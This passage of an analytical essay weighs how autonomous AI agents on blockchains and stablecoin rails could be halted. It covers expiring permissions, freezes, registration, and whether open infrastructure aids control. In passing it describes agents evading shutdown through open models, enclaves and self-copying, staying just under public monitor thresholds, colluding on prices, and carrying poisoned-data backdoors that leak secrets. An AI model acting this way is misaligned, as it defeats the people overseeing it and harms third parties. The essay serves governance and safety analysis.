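Owners can also die or lose their keys. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In their story, thieves have a living owner declared dead and inherit her agents. The designers respond with more witnesses and stricter identity checks, until the system depends on the kinds of institution that blockchains were meant to replace. An agent then hires people to pass the identity checks for it and becomes its own heir. The weakness is real, because a rule requiring a human owner depends on the check that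 the owner is human, but the story isn't evidence that this will happen.

#### Money that expires

A spending permission that expires can stop an agent without anyone acting. Suppose the operator must renew the analysis agent's permission every Friday. If the operator dies on Monday, the agent can't spend after that Friday. The operator decides whether the agent continues, so the agent has an owner again, although the ledger that enforces the deadline can remain decentralised.

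The deadline covers only money in that wallet. If customers can pay into a second wallet that the agent controls, the agent can continue without the operator's approval. Relying on an agent to run out of money is an even weaker safeguard, because an admirer or a criminal could send it more.

#### Duties on hosts and stablecoin issuers

A hosting company can switch off the machine, and a company that provides a model over the internet can close the agent's account. The law could require both to do so when an agent causes harm. But a model provider can't cut off an agent that uses an open model, which anyone can run, and a host can act only against the copies on its own machines. If the program is in an enclave, the host may not know that it is running the agent. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring automated purchases of computing for unusual patterns. That could reveal an agent that is copying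 itself, but it could also flag an ordinary business that is growing quickly.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze an agent's tokens without finding the machine it runs on. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether already freeze tokens when sanctions require it, according to Allen and colleagues. Because most x402 payments use stablecoins, a freeze could leave the analysis agent unable to pay its bills. Marino and Juels suggest that issuers could also ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint, before allowing an unusual payment.

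A stablecoin issuer can freeze an agent's funds only if it knows the agent's address and the agent hasn't exchanged its stablecoins for a currency such as ether, which has no issuer. The issuer can also freeze an honest agent's funds by mistake. Where a freeze does work, one company can stop the agent because it controls the money, even if the payments travel over a decentralised ledger.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, since agents can move to other companies and countries. That seems right, but making them rarer would still be useful. An agent that must avoid every large host, model provider and stablecoin will have higher costs and fewer customers, which makes it harder to earn enough to keep running.

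#### Legal registration

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier register of agents on a blockchain. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a legally recognised object and offers legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage owners to register voluntarily. Full registration also requires the owner to lodge a surety bond through a smart contract and accept a dispute-resolution procedure.

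If a fully registered analysis agent leaked the shop's delivery file, the shop would know which agent to bring a claim against, and the bond could pay at least part of the damages. But limited liability could help a careless owner avoid paying the rest. Qu and colleagues warn that giving agents full legal personhood could shield the people behind them, and recommend that those who enable or profit from an agent remain liable. Werbach would let courts hold a registered agent's owners liable in some cases.

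Registration alone doesn't stop an agent. A court could order the owner to shut it down, but the order would have no effect if the owner had no working key. Hu and Rong make the same objection to the corporate form proposed for AI agents in *How to Count AIs*, saying that it provides someone to sue but doesn't restore control over the software. A developer who wants to release an unstoppable agent also has little reason to register it. Hosts and stablecoin issuers could give developers a stronger reason by refusing to serve unregistered agents, but those companies would then decide which agents could operate, even if the register were on a decentralised ledger.

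## Does open infrastructure make agents easier to steer?

The people best placed to stop a runaway agent mostly work for companies, such as hosts and stablecoin issuers. Supporters of open infrastructure nevertheless expect it to make agents easier to steer. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many agents with different owners will deal with one another.
2. No single company should control who may take part.
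3. Public ledgers and cryptographic proofs can provide neutral records and enforce rules automatically.
4. These records and rules lead agents and their operators to behave better.
5. Agent systems as a whole therefore become easier to steer.

The conclusion that open infrastructure makes agents easier to steer can mean three things. The shop owner steers the purchasing agent by setting its limits and switching it off. A market steers many agents at once by rewarding good work and punishing cheats. A society steers agents if it can halt a whole class of them, for example every agent that runs a model with a dangerous flaw. A tool that helps with one of these may do nothing for another, or make it harder.

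### How supporters make the case

On 9 February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described how Ethereum and AI could work together, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026). He wants a future that keeps people free and avoids both catastrophe and permanent authoritarian rule. He sees Ethereum as an economic layer where programs can hire one another, put down deposits and eventually settle disputes, which would make it practical for AI to consist of many separately owned systems. He also wants people to run models on their own computers to propose transactions and check those that outside applications prepare.

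ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to help agents deal with each other securely in untrusted surroundings. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public research funder. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) raises the concern that, without such work, two people's agents would have to meet on a platform that controls identities, rules and fees. The programme favours cryptography and secure hardware, and its plans don't depend on a blockchain. It includes the Arena, a public competition with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Some contestants' only task will be to try to make other agents break their security rules.

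In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of agents that each fall short of it. They propose that such agents trade in a controlled market with deposits, reputations, automatic pauses and a tamper-proof log. They suggest that this arrangement may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate dealings between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

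Tomašev's team proposes a market with a central directory, which an agent can enter only if its identity is tied to a legally verified owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper, classifies agent markets by whether people designed them and by how freely activity crosses their borders. The team's market is designed and restricts what crosses its borders, whereas ERC-8004 lets anyone register.

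In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the AI researcher Goertzel says AGI itself should run on a worldwide network without a central owner. He leads SingularityNET, which is building such a network. He argues that any one country's lead in AI lasts only months before others catch up, so trying to win the race doesn't make anyone safe. He thinks decentralisation rules out some dangers but leaves others. Of the four plans, only his and Buterin's rely on a public blockchain.

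### Many agents, fewer owners and models

Tomašev and colleagues argue that we should expect many agents because a leading model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will combine cheaper specialists. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends.

Counting agents can overstate how many people own them. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or about one person for every 88 agents.

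Agents with different owners may also use the same model and so make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues point out that in open settings, nobody can observe how widely agents share models. Verifiable computation could help reveal this. If the shop asked five sellers to check a report, matching model commitments would show that all five had used the same model and that their checks were not independent.

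### What a company can do faster

*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists three kinds of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue systems. Preventing one company from controlling the agent market reduces the second risk, but it could increase the other two if nobody can then exclude a criminal or a rogue agent.

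Even without a public ledger, a market needn't belong to one company. Card payments, for example, pass between many banks under common rules. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to buy things. The seller, the seller's bank and the bank that issued the card can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

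Card networks and marketplaces also have staff and procedures for when something goes wrong. Three cases show how their response differs from that of a public ledger:

| Case | Marketplace and card network | Public ledger |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the purchasing agent's card details or key | The bank blocks the card and may reverse payments that the shop disputes | The owner can cancel the agent's key without asking a company, but nobody can reverse a final payment. A thief who has the owner's key may take everything |
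| A competitor falsely accuses the analysis agent of leaking a file | Staff can read both sides' messages and delete the accusation. They can also suspend the seller by mistake | The seller can post a reply but can't delete the accusation. No single company can remove the seller from the ledger |
| A court orders the analysis agent to stop trading | The marketplace closes its account | The court has to find the operator, the host or the stablecoin issuer. The agent's registration may remain |

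For an ordinary small purchase, the company-run system usually gives the shop better redress because employees can override the normal rules. Sellers bear some of the cost, for example when a dishonest buyer disputes a card payment for a good report. A final blockchain payment protects the seller from this.

The ledger works better when the company is at fault. Suppose a marketplace starts selling its own delivery analyses and removes the analysis agent from its listings. The agent's operator loses its 300 ratings and its customers. On a public registry, the ratings would survive and other search sites could still list the agent. People who trust their courts will want court orders to take effect quickly, but a government could also use such orders to make a marketplace exclude agents that work for the government's critics.

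### Where power gathers again

A ledger can be neutral while a few parties control the services people need to use it. For example, turnout is often low when token holders vote on the rules. If the holders of only 5% of the tokens vote, someone with 3% decides every question. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports that Buterin suggested in February that personal AI agents, trained on each holder's past actions, could vote for them. That would raise turnout but also give the companies that supply the models influence over the results. Goertzel's network might face the same problem, because SoCal Linux Expo's *The Path to Robust deAGI* describes it as coordinated by tokens and governed partly on-chain.

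Hardware is even more concentrated. A thousand independent enclave operators may all depend on two or three chip makers to certify their attestations. Most x402 payments use stablecoins that an issuer can freeze. Ten addresses wrote a third of the ERC-8004 ratings that ASPERN counted. Reid and colleagues explain that a reputation advantage can grow by itself, because agents with good ratings attract more work, and therefore more ratings, whether or not their work is better.

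Buterin replies that a large participant can be acceptable if it divides power internally. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports that he praises Lido, a pool that manages about 24% of the ether locked up to help run Ethereum. Dozens of operators share Lido's work, and stakeholders can veto decisions.

Supporters can also point to competition among search and scoring services, which all have access to the same public data. That argument is much weaker for chips, which take years and a lot of money to develop, and for stablecoins, which need reserves and many people willing to accept them.

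Concentration also makes it easier for courts to intervene, which complicates the argument. A court can send an order to a stablecoin issuer, but not to thousands of anonymous participants. Removing these central points would make the system more neutral, but it would also make its agents harder to halt.

### Rules that are hard to correct

Roberts (2026) reports in Fortune that Buterin wants Ethereum applications to pass a "walkaway test", meaning they keep running if their developers disappear. This is more reassuring for a record of payments than for a rule that turns out to be wrong.

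Suppose a registry's contract suspends any agent after three findings of misconduct, and a competitor discovers that it can buy false findings for $50 each. It can then get the analysis agent suspended for $150. If a company ran the registry, it could change the rule the same afternoon, but a contract that nobody can change would keep suspending honest agents until everyone moved to a new one.

Developers can let an administrator change the contract, but users must then trust the administrator. One compromise is to announce each change a week before it takes effect, so that users who object can leave. But the competitor could use that week to remove more sellers. An emergency power to pause the rule would solve this, although whoever held it could misuse it.

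Public rules are also easier to evade. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold that would trigger an intervention, so they want monitors to keep the thresholds secret and change them. But anyone can usually read a smart contract's rules. If a contract pauses agents that make more than 100 payments an hour, an agent can make 99. Monitors could keep the thresholds off-chain, but outsiders would then have to trust the monitors.

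### Good records and bad outcomes

Records and penalties influence operators more than models, and they have much less effect if an operator can quickly replace an agent. They also can't correct what a model was trained to do. Reid and colleagues cite research in which attackers poisoned a small part of a model's training data, creating a hidden behaviour that survived later training and leaked confidential information with more than 80% success. Neither a credential nor a proof of which model ran would reveal this behaviour.

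ARIA treats coordination as a separate problem that researchers can make progress on even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is reasonable for some tools, such as spending limits, which work whatever the agent's aims are. But ARIA also lists the danger that agents taught to use cryptography could collude against people. The Arena will score agents on completing their tasks and keeping to their own security policies. Two agents could score well on both while harming somebody outside the deal, unless the policies forbid it.

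Agents that are safe on their own can also do harm together. Suppose two sellers each charge $4 for a report that costs $1 to produce, and share 100 customers a day equally. Each earns $150 a day. If one cuts its price to $3.50 and takes every customer, it earns $250 a day until the other responds. But if the other's agent matches the cut within seconds, each earns $125 a day, so neither gains by cutting. Prices stay high even though the agents never exchange a message and nobody told them to collude. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn this behaviour just by watching the market.

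A public ledger could make collusion between sellers worse, because each seller can see its rivals' payments almost immediately. But investigators can see the same data, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching it for price-fixing and circular payments. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

Groups of agents can also reach bad judgements. In an experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This matters if smart contracts rely on AI judges to assess complex work, as Tomašev's team proposes, and those judges discuss cases before deciding them.

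### Proofs without a public ledger

Many of the benefits don't require an open blockchain. Suppose two banks, a consumer group, a university and a trade association run a shared register of agents. All five sign each entry, so none of them can alter the record alone. Owners must prove their legal identity. Sellers can still use credentials, attestations and proofs of which model ran. The shop pays by card.

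If a thief steals the card details, the bank blocks the card as usual. If somebody accuses the analysis agent of leaking a file, any three of the five organisations can suspend it, but the suspension lapses after three days unless an independent panel confirms it. A court knows where to send an order. If the organisations exclude an honest seller, the seller can take its signed ratings elsewhere and show who voted against it.

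This design gives up some openness. Three of the organisations could agree to shut out a competitor, and an anonymous seller couldn't take part at all. Tomašev and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. They write that their market needs some central enforcement, but warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. An open system has less central enforcement to capture, but Reid and colleagues find that nobody in such a system has the authority to issue or revoke identities for all agents.

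### One agent, a market and a class of agents

The case for open infrastructure is strongest when one owner directs one agent. David Christopher argues in Bankless' *AI's Safety Net Is Fraying* that giving an agent a wallet with $50 in it is much safer than giving it access to a bank account. The argument is sound, and the objections about collusion and token votes hardly affect it, but a prepaid card would do much the same. Working out what the owner wants is harder than limiting what the agent can spend. ARIA is seeking tools that turn an owner's vague wishes into precise rules, and tools that report afterwards what the agent did in a form the owner can check.

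Buterin doesn't want automation to remove people from this process. On 19 February he criticised a developer's plan for an agent that would earn its own money, improve itself and copy itself. "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing," he wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. So he supports an economy of agents, but not agents without owners, even though both could use the same ledger.

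Ratings, deposits and escrow are meant to deter misconduct in a market, and the objections about replaceable identities, shared models and collusion apply mainly to these measures. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding small taxes on dealings between agents to discourage spam and mass probing for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, the purchasing agent would pay 50 cents for 500 messages, while an attacker would pay $10,000 for ten million. Blockchain fees already have this effect on transactions, but they don't apply to the ordinary internet messages agents exchange.

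A market also has to reward safety. If a careful seller spends 40 cents more on each report and customers can't tell the difference, a careless seller can charge less and win their business. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful sellers charge more. An attestation could support such a certificate if customers understood what it covered.

Open infrastructure helps least when a society wants to halt a class of agents. The automatic pauses that Tomašev and colleagues propose range from slowing down a few agents to stopping all non-essential activity, and they work because someone runs the market. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across open registries, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried to force a general halt.

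One proposed change to Ethereum would make agents harder to halt. In February ForkLog described FOCIL, a mechanism that would let any of 17 randomly chosen participants get a transaction onto the ledger. The transaction would almost certainly go through within one or two 12-second slots, even if hostile parties controlled the usual route. This would protect a shop owner's urgent instruction to cancel a stolen key, but also a payment by an agent that a court had ordered to stop. A stablecoin issuer could still freeze the agent's tokens, because that power is built into the token's contract.

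Goertzel's network would also make a pause in AI development harder to enforce. Proposals for a pause depend on inspectors being able to find the large data centres that development requires. Goertzel intends his system to run on ordinary computers, and he accepts that this would leave no obvious installation to monitor.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes splitting the component that chooses each reasoning step into secret shares on many machines, to stop people from copying part of the network and giving it harmful goals. The machines would work out the next step together, and none would hold the whole component. If a dangerous task needed the cooperation of seven out of ten machines, any four could prevent it by refusing. This would be a real safeguard if the machines had independent owners. Goertzel concedes that an authorised group could still misuse the system,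 that an attacker might invent enough fake participants to form a group, and that people have yet to work out how to govern such a network. The mathematics is at an early stage, and he reports no tests.

Proofs could be more useful for a recall. If a developer found a dangerous flaw in a model, a public list of model commitments would show which agents ran it, much as serial numbers show which cars need repair. Owners could switch to another model, and hosts could cut off agents whose owners refused. But the list would include only agents whose operators had published a commitment, and an operator who meant to ignore a recall would have little reason to publish one.
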